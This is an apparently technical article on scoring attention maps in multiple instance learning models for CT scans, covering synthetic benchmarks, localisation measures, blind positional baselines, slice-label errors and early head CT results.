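Each kind of data came with three tasks. In the plain task, a bag is positive if it contains any member of population 1, as in the standard assumption. In the AND task it must contain both populations, and in the XOR task exactly one of them. Haab and colleagues were thinking of tumours, where two communities of cancer cells may help each other grow, or may make the tumour more sensitive to a drug when both are present. They counted both populations as key, but noted that importance has no standard definition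 in the AND and XOR tasks.

The models used the same attention formula as ABMIL. To imitate a researcher who has no instance labels, Haab and colleagues searched over many configurations of settings such as learning rate and layer sizes, and kept the five with the best validation accuracy on each task. They trained each configuration 100 times from different random starting points, for a total of 4,500 models over the nine tasks. They scored each model by its instance AUROC, the chance that a key instance in a positive bag gets more attention than an unimportant one. They counted a configuration as bad if at least 10% of its 100 models scored below 0.65.

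| Data | Task | Mean instance AUROC | Bad configurations | Correlation with accuracy | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Plain | 0.75 | 1 of 5 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Gaussian | AND | 0.59 | 5 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian | XOR | 0.72 | 5 of 5 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | Plain | 0.80 | 0 of 5 | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| MNIST | AND | 0.69 | 2 of 5 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| MNIST | XOR | 0.84 | 2 of 5 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
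| Single-cell | Plain | 0.76 | 1 of 5 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Single-cell | AND | 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Single-cell | XOR | 0.77 | 3 of 5 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

The correlation column shows the correlation between validation accuracy and instance AUROC across models of the same configuration. The last column shows the gap between the best and worst instance AUROC among the most accurate tenth of a configuration's models, for the configuration with the largest gap.

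On average, attention was better than chance on every task, and most models had reasonable maps. But 22 of the 45 configurations were bad, including 20 of the 30 on the AND and XOR tasks. Haab and colleagues call these silent failures because they can't be detected from the model's accuracy.

The plain Gaussian task is the clearest example. Every model from the selected configurations had 100% validation accuracy, but instance AUROC varied by 0.74 within one configuration. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the worst model in that configuration scored 0.26 or less, which means it usually gave key instances less attention than unimportant ones.

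Such a model can still be perfectly accurate because the classifier can separate the bags under almost any attention pattern. The sum of an instance's four numbers averages 0 for unimportant instances and 4 for key ones, and about half of the instances in a positive bag are key. With equal weights, the average sum is therefore close to 0 in a negative bag and close to 2 in a positive one, and random variation typically changes either figure by less than 0.2. If every unimportant instance had twice the weight of every key instance, the weighted average in a positive bag would still be about 1.3, far from 0. Training therefore does little to favor a sensible attention pattern.

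Single instances carried enough signal for a much better ranking than the models produced. Ranking instances by their total gives an instance AUROC of $\Phi(\sqrt{2})$, or 0.92, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is the highest AUROC possible on this task, and the models averaged 0.75. On the Gaussian AND task, ranking instances by the sum of only their last three numbers would give 0.89, and the models averaged 0.59.

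The choice of key instances may explain part of that low figure. If a model gives high attention to population 1 and treats population 2 like the background, it ranks half of the key instances perfectly and the other half at random, for an instance AUROC of 0.75. If population 2 gets less attention than the background, the AUROC falls to 0.5. The bag embedding can still contain enough of both populations for the classifier to detect the combination.

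Picking the most accurate models would not reliably avoid those with poor attention quality. On the MNIST and single-cell data, the correlations between accuracy and attention quality were close to zero. (Two of the correlations in the table are set to zero by convention because all the models had the same perfect accuracy.) Accuracy did help predict attention quality on the Gaussian AND and XOR tasks, but the most accurate tenth of one configuration's AND models still differed by 0.69 in attention quality.

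Haab and colleagues also plotted the attention weights. A typical good model gave all unimportant instances about the same low weight, and gave key instances weights that rose steeply with distance from the boundary between the two groups. A bad model gave the same weight to all but a small minority of instances, which were not necessarily key. A bad model's attention map is especially misleading after rescaling, because it shows a few bright spots on a dark background, much as a small lesion would.

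The experiment's main weakness as a guide to medical images is that its positive bags held many key instances, about 125 each in the plain task. Haab and colleagues report that their results changed little with other proportions, except when a population was extremely rare or the bags were very small. But extreme rarity is normal in pathology, where a small tumour may occupy only a handful of several thousand patches. Equal weights would dilute such a signal almost to nothing, so a model would gain more from finding the right patches but would have fewer examples of them to learn from.

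### Averaging the attention of 20 models

Since most models had reasonable attention, Haab and colleagues averaged the attention weights of 20 models for each bag. The 20 models either shared one configuration and differed only in their random starting points, or came from several configurations. The table shows the share of cases with an instance AUROC of 0.65 or less on four of the tasks.

| Task | Single models | 20 models, one configuration | 20 models, several configurations |
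|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, plain | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Gaussian, AND | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| Gaussian, XOR | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, AND | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |

On the other five tasks, between 1.3% and 11.3% of single models had bad attention, and no ensemble of 20 did. Mixing configurations was usually safer. The figures for ensembles with one configuration are averages over five configurations. Ensembling failed badly for some of these and worked for the rest, and a researcher without instance labels would not know which kind they had picked.

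Averaging cancels only the errors that differ from model to model, so errors that the models share remain. Haab and colleagues suspect that the failing ensembles contained models that agreed poorly with one another, and suggest a majority vote might work better than an average. That would require most models to be right about most instances, which is doubtful when 69% of single models are bad.

An average attention map does not describe any particular model, however well the averaging is done. If a hospital made its predictions with one model but displayed the average attention of 20, the map might correctly identify the diseased slices but misrepresent which slices drove the model's prediction. This is acceptable if the goal is to find the diseased slices, but an auditor needs to know about the model in use, including its mistakes.

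### A faint signal in neighbouring slices

The instances in the Gaussian bags have no order, and each key instance is fairly easy to recognise by itself. CT slices are ordered, so a radiologist who is unsure about one slice can look at the next. *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes, 2025) introduces a dataset, Shifted Mean MIL, in which this kind of context matters. Each slice consists of 768 random numbers, the length of a common image encoder's embedding. Each number has mean 0 and variance 1, except that a positive bag contains a block of consecutive slices in which the first number has a higher mean.

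In the original version, bags had 15 to 45 slices, the block had 3, and the shift was 2. Harvey and colleagues measured only bag predictions on this version. Even with 10,000 training bags, ABMIL's AUROC was at least 0.04 below the best possible, and TransMIL's was at least 0.03 below. SmAP's was within 0.014 of the best possible.

When they then set TransMIL's parameters by hand, the model almost matched the best possible classifier. So the architecture could represent a near-optimal solution that training did not find. With blocks of a single slice, where context is useless, hand-set versions of ABMIL and max pooling matched the best possible classifier.

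For their 2026 benchmark, Harvey and colleagues adjusted the synthetic bags to resemble the RSNA head CT scans, with 20 to 60 slices per bag and a block of 12 key slices. They also reduced the shift to 0.5, so that no single slice would be enough to determine a bag's label. With this shift, the first number of a key slice is closer to the background mean than to its own mean 40% of the time.

In *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, Harvey and colleagues scored attention on this version, using 10,000 training bags, 1,000 test bags and three random seeds. They measured localisation AUROC, the chance that a key slice gets more attention than a non-key slice in the same bag, averaged over the positive bags. They included a centred Gaussian baseline, which ignores the image and weights slices by a fixed bell curve that peaks at the middle slice.

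| Method | Localisation AUROC | Bag AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.500 | 0.752 ± 0.002 |
| ABMIL | 0.546 ± 0.054 | 0.751 ± 0.003 |
| TransMIL | 0.593 ± 0.131 | 0.763 ± 0.016 |
| SmAP | 0.693 ± 0.030 | 0.771 ± 0.008 |
| Centred Gaussian | 0.689 ± 0.015 | none |
| Best possible | 0.884 ± 0.004 | 0.810 ± 0.006 |

ABMIL looks poor next to a best possible score of 0.884, but it never had a chance of getting close. Let $X$ be the first number in a key slice and $Y$ the first number in another slice of the same bag. Their difference is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and variance 2, so

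$$P(X > Y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.64 .$$

Ranking slices by the first number gives 0.64, the best possible result on this data for any rule that scores each slice by itself, because the other 767 numbers are pure noise and a higher first number always makes a slice more likely to be key. ABMIL also scores each slice by itself, and the softmax preserves the order of the scores, so ABMIL cannot exceed 0.64 however well it trains. Its actual score is 0.546, about a third of the way from chance to that limit.

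SmAP's 0.693 is above the limit, so it benefits from neighbouring slices. For example, averaging the first number over three adjacent slices cuts the noise variance to a third, which raises 0.64 to about 0.73 for slices well away from the edges of the block.

The centred Gaussian also beats ABMIL's limit, although it uses no information from the slices. It does well because slices near the middle of a bag are more likely to fall in the key block. In a bag of 40 slices, a block of 12 can start in 29 places. Only one of these 29 blocks contains the first slice, but each slice from the 12th to the 29th is in 12 of them. Favouring the middle therefore gives a localisation AUROC of about 0.67 at this bag length. SmAP, which does use the slices, was no better than the Gaussian within the margin of error.

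The best possible score comes from combining both sources of information, and Harvey and colleagues derived it from Bayes' rule. Call the first slice of the block $u$. Before seeing the data, every start that fits in the bag is equally likely. Write $x_j$ for the first number of slice $j$. If slice $j$ is in the block, its value is $\exp(0.5\,x_j - 0.125)$ times as likely as it would be under background noise. Multiplying over the 12 slices of a block and dropping the constants gives

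$$p(u \mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(0.5 \sum_{j=u}^{u+11} x_j\Big).$$

The probability that slice $j$ is key is then the sum of $p(u \mid x)$ over all blocks that contain it. Ranking slices by this probability gives the highest expected localisation AUROC, because every positive bag has the same number of key slices.

A smaller example of the rule has six slices, a block of three and the same shift of 0.5. The four possible blocks have sums of 0.9, 2.4, 0.3 and 1.5 and probabilities of 0.19, 0.41, 0.14 and 0.26.

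| Slice | First number | Blocks that contain it | Probability of being key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1, 2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.81 |
| 5 | −0.9 | 3, 4 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.26 |

Slice 3 has a below-average value but ranks second because it lies near the middle and between two high-value slices. Slice 6 ranks second to last, though its value is fairly high. If ABMIL learned the task perfectly, it would have to rank both slices by their own values.

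Why did ABMIL not even reach 0.64? The bag scores suggest an answer. Mean pooling averages the first number over all $S$ slices of a bag. This average has variance $1/S$ and a mean of 0 in a negative bag and $12 \times 0.5 / S = 6/S$ in a positive one, so for two bags of equal length the AUROC should be

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{6/S}{\sqrt{2/S}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{6}{\sqrt{2S}}\right).$$

The best score a plain average can reach is 0.83 for bags of 20 slices, 0.75 for 40 and 0.71 for 60, or about 0.75 overall after allowing for pairs of bags with different lengths. Mean pooling scored 0.752, which is about that limit, and ABMIL's learned weights did not improve on it.

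The attention weights could hardly have added much to the plain average. If they rise gently with $x_j$, in proportion to $\exp(\beta x_j)$ for a small $\beta$, the weighted average is approximately the plain average plus $\beta$ times the variance of the $x_j$ within the bag, so the variance is the only new information. In a positive bag of 40 slices, the expected variance is about 5% higher than in a negative one, but chance alone typically changes a bag's variance by more than 20%. ABMIL's training signal for where to attend is therefore very weak on this data, even though the key slices make the bag positive.

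Mean pooling also shows how much label agreement and faithfulness can differ. It weights all slices equally, so its localisation AUROC is exactly chance. But its predictions depend on the key slices, because a positive bag without them is statistically the same as a negative one. The information about which slices are key is in the classifier's value for each slice. Mean pooling's bag score is about as high as theory allows, so its classifier must respond mainly to the first number. Ranking slices by these values should therefore give a localisation AUROC close to 0.64, which is higher than that of ABMIL's attention.

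Shifted Mean MIL is probably harder than detecting real bleeding in one respect, because blood is often obvious in a single slice. It is mainly useful for showing that a model can classify fairly well while its attention barely localises the key instances. TransMIL is another example, with a standard deviation across the three seeds of 0.016 for bag AUROC but 0.131 for localisation AUROC. The latter resembles the variation between retrainings that Haab and colleagues found.

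### When the evidence is something missing

In the experiments so far, positive and negative bags differed only in their key instances. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) tests what happens when the training bags can also be classified in an easier but wrong way. It calls its datasets algorithmic unit tests, after the small checks programmers write to catch software errors.

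Raff and Holt's basic test covers the standard MIL assumption. Positive bags contain one to four key instances among background noise. In training, every negative bag contains a bait instance that is very easy to recognise. A model can learn either the correct rule, that a bag is positive if it contains a key instance, or the wrong rule, that a bag is positive if it lacks the bait. At test time, Raff and Holt move the bait to the positive bags. This should not affect the predictions of a model that follows the standard assumption, because under that assumption no instance can make a bag negative. A model fails if its AUROC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 at test time.

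Two further tests use a task like AND, where a bag is positive only if it contains two different kinds of key instance. One has the same bait. The other has no bait, but its negative test bags contain 35 to 40 copies of one kind of key instance, to catch models that count key instances without telling the two kinds apart. Raff and Holt trained each deep model on 100,000 bags and tested it on 10,000. In the table, mi-Net is an older network that scores every instance and takes the maximum, and CausalMIL is a newer model designed around the standard assumption.

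| Model | Standard test | Two kinds, with bait | Two kinds, changed counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling layer of Ilse and colleagues | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| mi-Net | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.602 |

On the standard test, attention pooling and TransMIL both had a training AUROC of 1.000 and a test AUROC of 0.000. They ranked every negative test bag above every positive one, so they must have learned the wrong rule. The results for mi-Net and CausalMIL on the other two tests matter less, because neither model was designed for tasks that need two kinds of key instance.

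Raff and Holt did not examine the attention weights, so their results measure neither label agreement nor faithfulness. But the results bear on how to read an attention map, because when a model relies on the absence of an instance, nothing in a positive bag drives the prediction. In an ABMIL model with a linear classifier, for example, the bait might have a value of −10, every other instance a value of 0, and the constant $b$ a value of 1. A bag with the bait then scores $1 - 10a$, where $a$ is the bait's attention weight, so the score is negative when $a$ is more than 0.1. A bag without the bait scores 1 whatever the weights are. Its map will still highlight some instances, possibly even the true key instances, but removing them would not change the prediction.

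Something similar could happen in a hospital. Suppose the healthy scans in a training set come from a clinic whose protocol includes a few slices of the neck, and the scans with bleeding come from an emergency department that leaves them out. A model could learn to call a scan positive when it has no neck slices. No heatmap of an emergency scan could show this, but a heatmap of a healthy scan might if it highlighted the neck slices.

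The tests show that nothing in the architecture prevents attention models from relying on absence. They do not show that attention models usually do so, because the bait makes the wrong rule much easier to learn than the right one. mi-Net, by contrast, takes the maximum instance score, so adding an instance to a bag can never lower the bag's score, and the highest-scoring instance alone determines the prediction.

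SIL, an older method that deliberately ignores the MIL assumption, passed the standard test with an AUROC of 0.998. Raff and Holt therefore recommend using the tests to rule models out rather than to certify them.

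## How to score attention against labels on every slice

The key instances are known in synthetic bags, but on real scans an expert must mark each slice as positive or negative before label agreement can be measured. A researcher trains the model on scan labels alone, then compares its attention weights on new scans with the expert's marks. The result depends on the measure, the baseline and several decisions that papers often mention only in an appendix.

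### Three measures on one scan

Take a scan of eight slices with blood in slices 4, 5 and 6, and a model that divides its attention like this:

| Slice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood? | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Attention | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Attention correctness is the total attention on the positive slices, $\sum_j a_j y_j$. Here it is 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.30. The measure comes from *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2016), a study of models that write captions for photographs. These models compute a new attention map for each word, and Liu and colleagues added up the attention inside the box that annotators had drawn around the object the word refers to. When the model had to reproduce the annotators' own captions, it scored 0.38, compared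 with 0.32 for uniform attention. The uniform score is that high because the boxes covered about a third of the image on average.

Localisation AUROC, used above for the synthetic bags, is the share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive slice gets more attention, with each tie counted as half a pair. The scan has three positive and five negative slices, which makes 15 pairs. Slice 4 gets more attention than three of the negative slices, so it scores 3. Slice 5 gets more than two and ties with slice 3, so it scores 2.5. Slice 6 only ties with slices 1 and 2, so it scores 1. The total is 6.5 out of 15, an AUROC of 0.433.

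AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, depends on how many negative slices rank above the positive ones. To calculate it, we rank the slices from most to least attended and, at each positive slice, find the share of slices so far that are positive, counting tied slices together. Slice 4 comes third, after two negative slices, so its share is 1/3. Slice 5 ties with slice 3, which gives 2/5, and slice 6 ties with slices 1 and 2, which gives 3/8. The AUPRC is the average of the three shares, 0.37.

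Uniform attention would get 0.375 for correctness, 0.5 for AUROC and 0.375 for AUPRC, so this map is worse than uniform on all three measures. The uniform AUROC is always 0.5. The other two values equal the share of slices that are positive, which varies between datasets. In Harvey and colleagues' experiments, uniform attention had an average AUPRC of 0.359 on head CT, 0.188 on chest CT and 0.104 on abdominal CT. An AUPRC of 0.3 would therefore be worse than uniform on the head scans but almost three times the uniform value on the abdominal scans.

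The measures can disagree sharply about the same map. This table scores four other maps on the eight-slice scan:

| Map | Correctness | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| All attention on slice 4 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.583 |
| 0.13 on each positive slice, 0.122 on each negative | 0.390 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Centred Gaussian | 0.695 | 0.867 | 0.756 |

If a scan has three bleeding slices, an attention map can get perfect correctness by highlighting only one of them. AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order of the weights, so a map can get a perfect AUROC and still be too flat for anyone to see the lesion on a heatmap. Correctness better measures how much of the pooled embedding comes from positive slices, but the order of the weights matters more when attention is used to replace slice labels.

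AUROC can also be misleadingly high when positive slices are rare. Suppose 10 slices out of 200 are positive and a model ranks 10 negative slices first, followed by the 10 positive ones. The AUROC is 180/190, or 0.95, but the AUPRC is only 0.33, and a radiologist who opened the ten highest-ranked slices would find no positive slices. This problem matters more for chest and abdominal scans than for head scans, because a typical lesion covers a much smaller share of the slices.

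### A baseline that ignores the image

The last row of the table is the centred Gaussian baseline. Harvey and colleagues defined it for a scan of $S$ slices as

$$a_j \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,(j - S/2)^2\right),$$

a bell curve with mean $S/2$ and a standard deviation of one slice. With eight slices the mean is 4, and the weights are 0.004, 0.054, 0.242, 0.399, 0.242, 0.054, 0.004 and nearly zero. The three positive slices hold 0.695 of the total. Slice 4 beats all five negative slices, slice 5 beats four and ties with slice 3, and slice 6 beats three and ties with slice 2, minus its loss to slice 3. That is 13 wins out of 15, or 0.867.

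The baseline does well here because the lesion is near the middle of the scan, where bleeding usually is in the head CT collection. The baseline's AUROC would be only 0.13 for a three-slice lesion at the far end of this scan. But favouring the middle beat chance on average even in the synthetic bags, where the key slices could start anywhere, and the average is higher when lesions cluster mid-scan.

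This makes 0.5 the wrong bar. A slice through the middle of the head looks different from one through the top of the skull, and the embeddings presumably reflect that. A model could therefore learn to attend to mid-brain anatomy in every patient, healthy or not, and get a localisation AUROC far above 0.5 without detecting any blood. Only a score above the blind baseline is good evidence that the attention responds to where the lesion is in this particular patient. (The converse doesn't hold. A map could contain real information about the lesion and still lose to the baseline because it makes no use of position.)

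Before the central Gaussian was used on CT, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) applied it to photographs in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, where models learn to locate objects from image-level labels only. They described this task as multiple-instance learning, with the patches of a photograph as the instances. Their blind baseline averaged 50.5 over three datasets, against 64.5 for class activation mapping, the standard method, so the learned maps clearly contained information that the baseline lacked. On CT the comparison is much closer, and Harvey and colleagues found that the baseline outscored ABMIL on head, chest and abdominal scans. Castro-Macías and colleagues had earlier compared ten MIL models on a subset of the head scans without a blind baseline, so readers can use their localisation scores to rank the models but not to tell whether any of them beat a fixed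 curve.

The baseline's width affects its correctness but not its AUROC. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, correctness on the eight-slice scan falls from 0.695 to 0.523, while AUROC stays at 0.867. With a standard deviation of 1, about 99% of the attention falls on five slices however long the scan is, so the baseline's correctness is close to the share of those five slices that are positive. The baseline will often beat a trained model on correctness because it is narrow.

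Slice labels also influenced the choice of baseline. Harvey and colleagues chose it partly because a brief look at the head CT slice labels suggested that bleeding was often near the middle of the scan. This probably gives the baseline only a small advantage, because a clinician could have said the same without the labels and one fixed curve leaves little room for tuning.

One blind baseline may not be enough, because which baseline is strongest can depend on the measure. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested heatmaps for a model that detects AI-generated and AI-edited photographs against three controls that don't use the model (random noise, a central blob and the edges in the image). The central blob was the strongest control when scored by per-pixel average precision. The edge map was strongest when scored by whether the brightest point fell inside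 the edited region. It scored 0.65, higher than every real heatmap that covered all the test images. Kuturin and colleagues therefore compared each method with the best control for each measure, image by image, and required the confidence interval for the difference to exclude zero.

### Choices that change the score

Researchers score only positive scans. In a healthy scan, attention correctness is zero for every possible map, and AUROC is undefined because there are no positive slices to compare with the negative ones. This scoring therefore does not penalize a model for highlighting a slice in a healthy patient. Harvey and colleagues describe what attention should look like in a negative bag as an open problem.

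"Positive" here refers to the true label, so the average includes scans that the model classified as negative. A user who looks at heatmaps only after a positive prediction would see a different set. The choice of set can change the score substantially. Kuturin and colleagues' detector flagged only 75 of 200 edited photographs, and when they gave every missed photograph a score of zero, the average precision of their best heatmap fell from 0.466 to 0.200.

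The next choice is between computing AUROC within each scan and then averaging, and ranking all slices from all scans in one list. Harvey and colleagues average over scans. Pooling can badly distort the result, because attention weights from different scans are not comparable. Suppose a model gives each bleeding slice exactly three times the weight of each clean slice in the same scan:

| Scan | Bleeding slices | Clean slices | Weight if bleeding | Weight if clean |
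|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 18 | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| Long | 30 | 30 | 0.025 | 0.008 |

The AUROC is 1.0 within each scan. When the slices from both scans are pooled into a single list, the clean slices of the short scan rank above all 30 bleeding slices of the long one, and the AUROC drops to 0.65. Averaging the per-scan AUROCs avoids this, but it counts a scan with one positive slice as heavily as a scan with thirty.

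The same problem arises with F1, which combines precision and recall and needs a threshold for calling a slice positive. Castro-Macías and colleagues used F1 along with AUROC and scored the attention values before the softmax, which removes the distortion caused by scan length without changing the order of slices within a scan. They picked each model's best threshold on the validation scans, which presumably requires slice labels for those scans.

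For models other than ABMIL, researchers also have to decide what counts as the attention. TransMIL in the experiments of Harvey and colleagues has two self-attention layers with eight heads each, where a head is a separate set of attention weights. They took the weights that the class token gives to the slices in the second layer, averaged them over the heads and dropped the weight the token gives to itself. (What remains no longer sums to one. This doesn't affect AUROC, but attention correctness would require rescaling.)

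Averaging attention across heads can hide a head that localises well. Suppose one head divides its attention equally among the three bleeding slices of the eight-slice scan, another puts all its attention on slice 8, and the other six are uniform. The first head alone has an AUROC of 1.0 and a correctness of 1.0, while the average has an AUROC of 0.8 and a correctness of 0.41. Averaging is still fairer than picking the best head, which would require slice labels. But the score describes the averaged map, not any individual head.

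Max pooling has no attention weights, so Harvey and colleagues gave each slice a weight equal to the share of the 768 embedding positions in which that slice supplies the maximum. This is a reasonable substitute, though a slice can supply many maxima that the classifier does not use.

### How slice labels are made and how they err

Annotators labeled each slice in the RSNA head CT collection for five types of bleeding. *Accurate and Efficient Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification* explains that a slice with at least one type automatically counts as positive for bleeding. The annotators did not know the patient's age, medical history or previous scans, or how acute the symptoms were.

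Labelling rules differ between datasets. In the head CT dataset of *A joint convolutional-recurrent neural network with an attention mechanism*, five neuroradiologists could consult all the clinical data. They marked slices with tumours, stroke damage or metal instruments as negative unless blood was also visible. They marked slices taken after an operation as positive only if these showed bleeding apart from the surgical changes. The dataset was too large for a second reader to check every image, so errors can remain, and the paper gives skipped bleeding slices as an example.

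One missed label can change a scan's score considerably. If slice 7 of the eight-slice scan contained faint blood that the annotator missed, correcting the label would raise the model's correctness from 0.30 to 0.60 and its AUROC from 0.433 to 0.656, while the centred Gaussian's AUROC would fall from 0.867 to 0.719. Random labelling errors partly cancel out over thousands of scans, but they still move every method's score towards that of uniform attention, so good maps look worse than they are.

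A rule about what to mark causes a different problem, because its effect doesn't average out. The labels mark only visible blood, so a model scores lower for relying on displaced brain tissue in slices without blood, just as it would for relying on a surgical drain.

Labels made without a human annotator also have errors. Kuturin and colleagues compared their heatmaps with the region that each editing tool had been told to change. With one of the tools, a median of 34.5% of the area that actually changed lay outside that region.

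### Choosing the model without slice labels

Harvey and colleagues tried 32 combinations of learning rate and regularisation strength for each method, and trained each for up to 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). They chose the combination and stopping point using only the scan labels, keeping the slice labels for the final scoring and the ceilings.

This restriction matters because equally accurate models can differ greatly in attention quality, as Haab and colleagues found on synthetic bags. A researcher with instance labels could pick the model with the best attention and report an excellent score. A hospital can't make that selection without instance labels, so its model might have much worse attention than the reported score suggests.

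Object localisation in photographs has had this problem too. Choe and colleagues found that developers had tuned their methods with location labels, sometimes from the test set, although the task is meant to do without them. When every method was tuned on the same small set of labelled images, five newer methods all averaged slightly below class activation mapping, which they were supposed to improve on. Choe and colleagues then trained a simple localiser directly on those images, between 5 and 25 per class. It averaged 72.3, against 64.5 for the best method that used them only for tuning. Anyone with enough slice labels to choose a model should therefore check whether training on them would work better.

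*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens without location labels. On photographs of birds, localisation typically peaked early in training and then got worse, while classification accuracy peaked later. Stopping at the best classification accuracy therefore lowered localisation scores considerably.

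Choe and colleagues think some location labels are unavoidable and want every method to get the same number of them. Murtaza and colleagues object that real users have no location labels, and propose choosing models with rough boxes that existing software draws. In their tests, this worked about as well as using human-drawn boxes. It is less clear whether an equivalent would work for CT slices, since software that finds everyday objects may not find blood. Selecting models by scan labels is the right way to test what attention learns from those labels alone, even though it gives lower scores.

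### A ceiling from slice labels

A localisation AUROC of 0.7 is hard to judge without knowing the best achievable score. For synthetic data, we can calculate that score exactly using Bayes' rule. For real scans, Harvey and colleagues estimated a "best-in-class ceiling" by training a classifier on the slice labels that the MIL models never see.

The classifier uses the same frozen embeddings as the MIL models. To predict the label of one slice, it passes a window of consecutive embeddings centred on that slice through a convolutional layer as wide as the window, then through a linear classifier. The window is 12 slices for head CT, 35 for chest CT and 29 for abdominal CT. These are the average lengths of a run of positive slices in each collection, where gaps of up to three negative slices don't break a run. For head CT, the input for each slice is therefore 12 embeddings of 768 numbers each,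 or 9,216 numbers.

The classifier sees a window of slices because some MIL models combine information from neighbouring slices. If it saw only one slice at a time, it could set the ceiling too low, as it would have on the synthetic bags.

This ceiling is an estimate, not a strict upper bound. A single window length suits some lesions better than others. In the chest scans, runs of positive slices have a mean length of 35 slices and a median of 16, and one run in twenty is at least 137 slices long. The classifier also can't use anything outside its window. On chest CT, one MIL model trained with scan labels had an AUPRC of 0.535, above the ceiling of 0.528.

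### What a low score can mean

If a model scores 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, the embeddings contain enough information to find the lesion, but the attention isn't using it. Either training produced poor weights, or the model learned to use evidence that the labels don't mark.

If the ceiling is also low, the attention weights may not be the cause of the low score. Harvey and colleagues use an encoder that was trained on everyday photographs and receives each slice at 224 by 224 pixels, so the embedding might contain little information about a small tear in an organ. Noisy slice labels would also lower the ceiling. On abdominal CT the ceiling is only 0.717, and any attention weights over those embeddings are unlikely to score much higher.

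Evidence outside the labels is the hardest case, because a better model doesn't solve it. Choe and colleagues give the example of finding ducks in photographs. Suppose each patch is scored by the true probability that an image containing it is labelled "duck". If water predicts the label better than a duck's feet do, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. The scores then fail to show where the duck is, even though they are correct probabilities. Choe and colleagues suggest adding photographs of water without ducks. The equivalent for the surgical drain would be scans that show a drain but no bleeding.

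A high score doesn't establish that the attended slices caused the prediction, because this design doesn't test how changing the input affects the output. Harvey and colleagues make the same point about closer agreement with expert annotations. Kuturin and colleagues measured both how well heatmaps matched the edited regions of photographs and how much the highlighted regions affected the detector. They tested the effect by blurring those regions. The central blob matched the edited regions about as well as the best heatmap did, with an average precision of 0.46, but blurring the centre had no clearly larger effect on the detector than blurring random regions. Occlusion, which covers each part of the image in turn and records how the output changes, had an average precision of only 0.26 but was among the best at finding regions that affected the detector. The centred Gaussian on the eight-slice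 scan has an AUROC of 0.867, even though no model used it to predict anything.

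## Results on CT scans with a label on every slice

Studies of head CT published between 2019 and 2024 reported that attention picked out slices with bleeding fairly well, but none of them compared it with a baseline that ignores the image. When Harvey and colleagues made that comparison in 2026, a fixed curve over the middle of the scan matched or beat almost every existing MIL method they tested.

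### Early results on head CT

Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly Weak Supervision of Deep Learning Models for Head CT*, trained an ABMIL model on 4,000 head scans from their institution's archive. A radiology fellow wrote seven rules to extract labels from the written reports, for example by looking for the word "hemorrhage" without a "no" nearby, instead of labelling the scans by hand. This took less than ten hours of clinician time. The model's scan-level AUROC averaged 0.91 on hand-labelled scans.

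Saab and colleagues checked the attention weights on 15 positive scans in which a radiologist had outlined the blood. Among the 10% of slices with the most attention, 93% showed blood, and among the top 20%, 83% did. Each scan had 32 slices, so the 93% is about 42 of 45 slices, from only 15 patients.

In the RSNA head CT collection, the middle few slices of a positive scan show blood about 70% of the time. The attention weights in Saab and colleagues' model therefore probably did more than favour the middle slices. But their patients may have had larger or more central bleeds, and Saab and colleagues did not report how often the middle slices in their own scans were positive.

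They also measured how unevenly the model spread its attention, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all slices have equal weight and close to 1 when one slice has nearly all the weight. The coefficient had a correlation of 0.97 with the predicted probability of bleeding. The model spread its attention almost evenly over scans it predicted to be healthy and concentrated it on a few slices in scans it predicted to be positive. A heatmap that rescales the weights within each scan would hide this difference.

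Wu, Castro-Macías and colleagues (2023), in *Smooth Attention for Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, used 1,150 scans from the RSNA collection and kept 150 for testing. They added a penalty that makes neighbouring slices' attention scores more alike. They counted a slice as positive if the model classified the scan as positive and gave the slice more than an equal share of the attention. At the best penalty strength they tried, slice accuracy rose from 0.751 to 0.834, and F1 rose from 0.579 to 0.686.

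The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because it is unclear which slices they cover. Only 806 of the 5,254 test slices (15%) showed blood, so calling every slice normal would give an accuracy of 0.847 over the whole test set, higher than either model's. But the precision and recall that Wu and colleagues report imply that about 30% of the slices they scored were positive. They may have scored only slices from positive scans, where calling every slice normal would give an accuracy of about 0.7.

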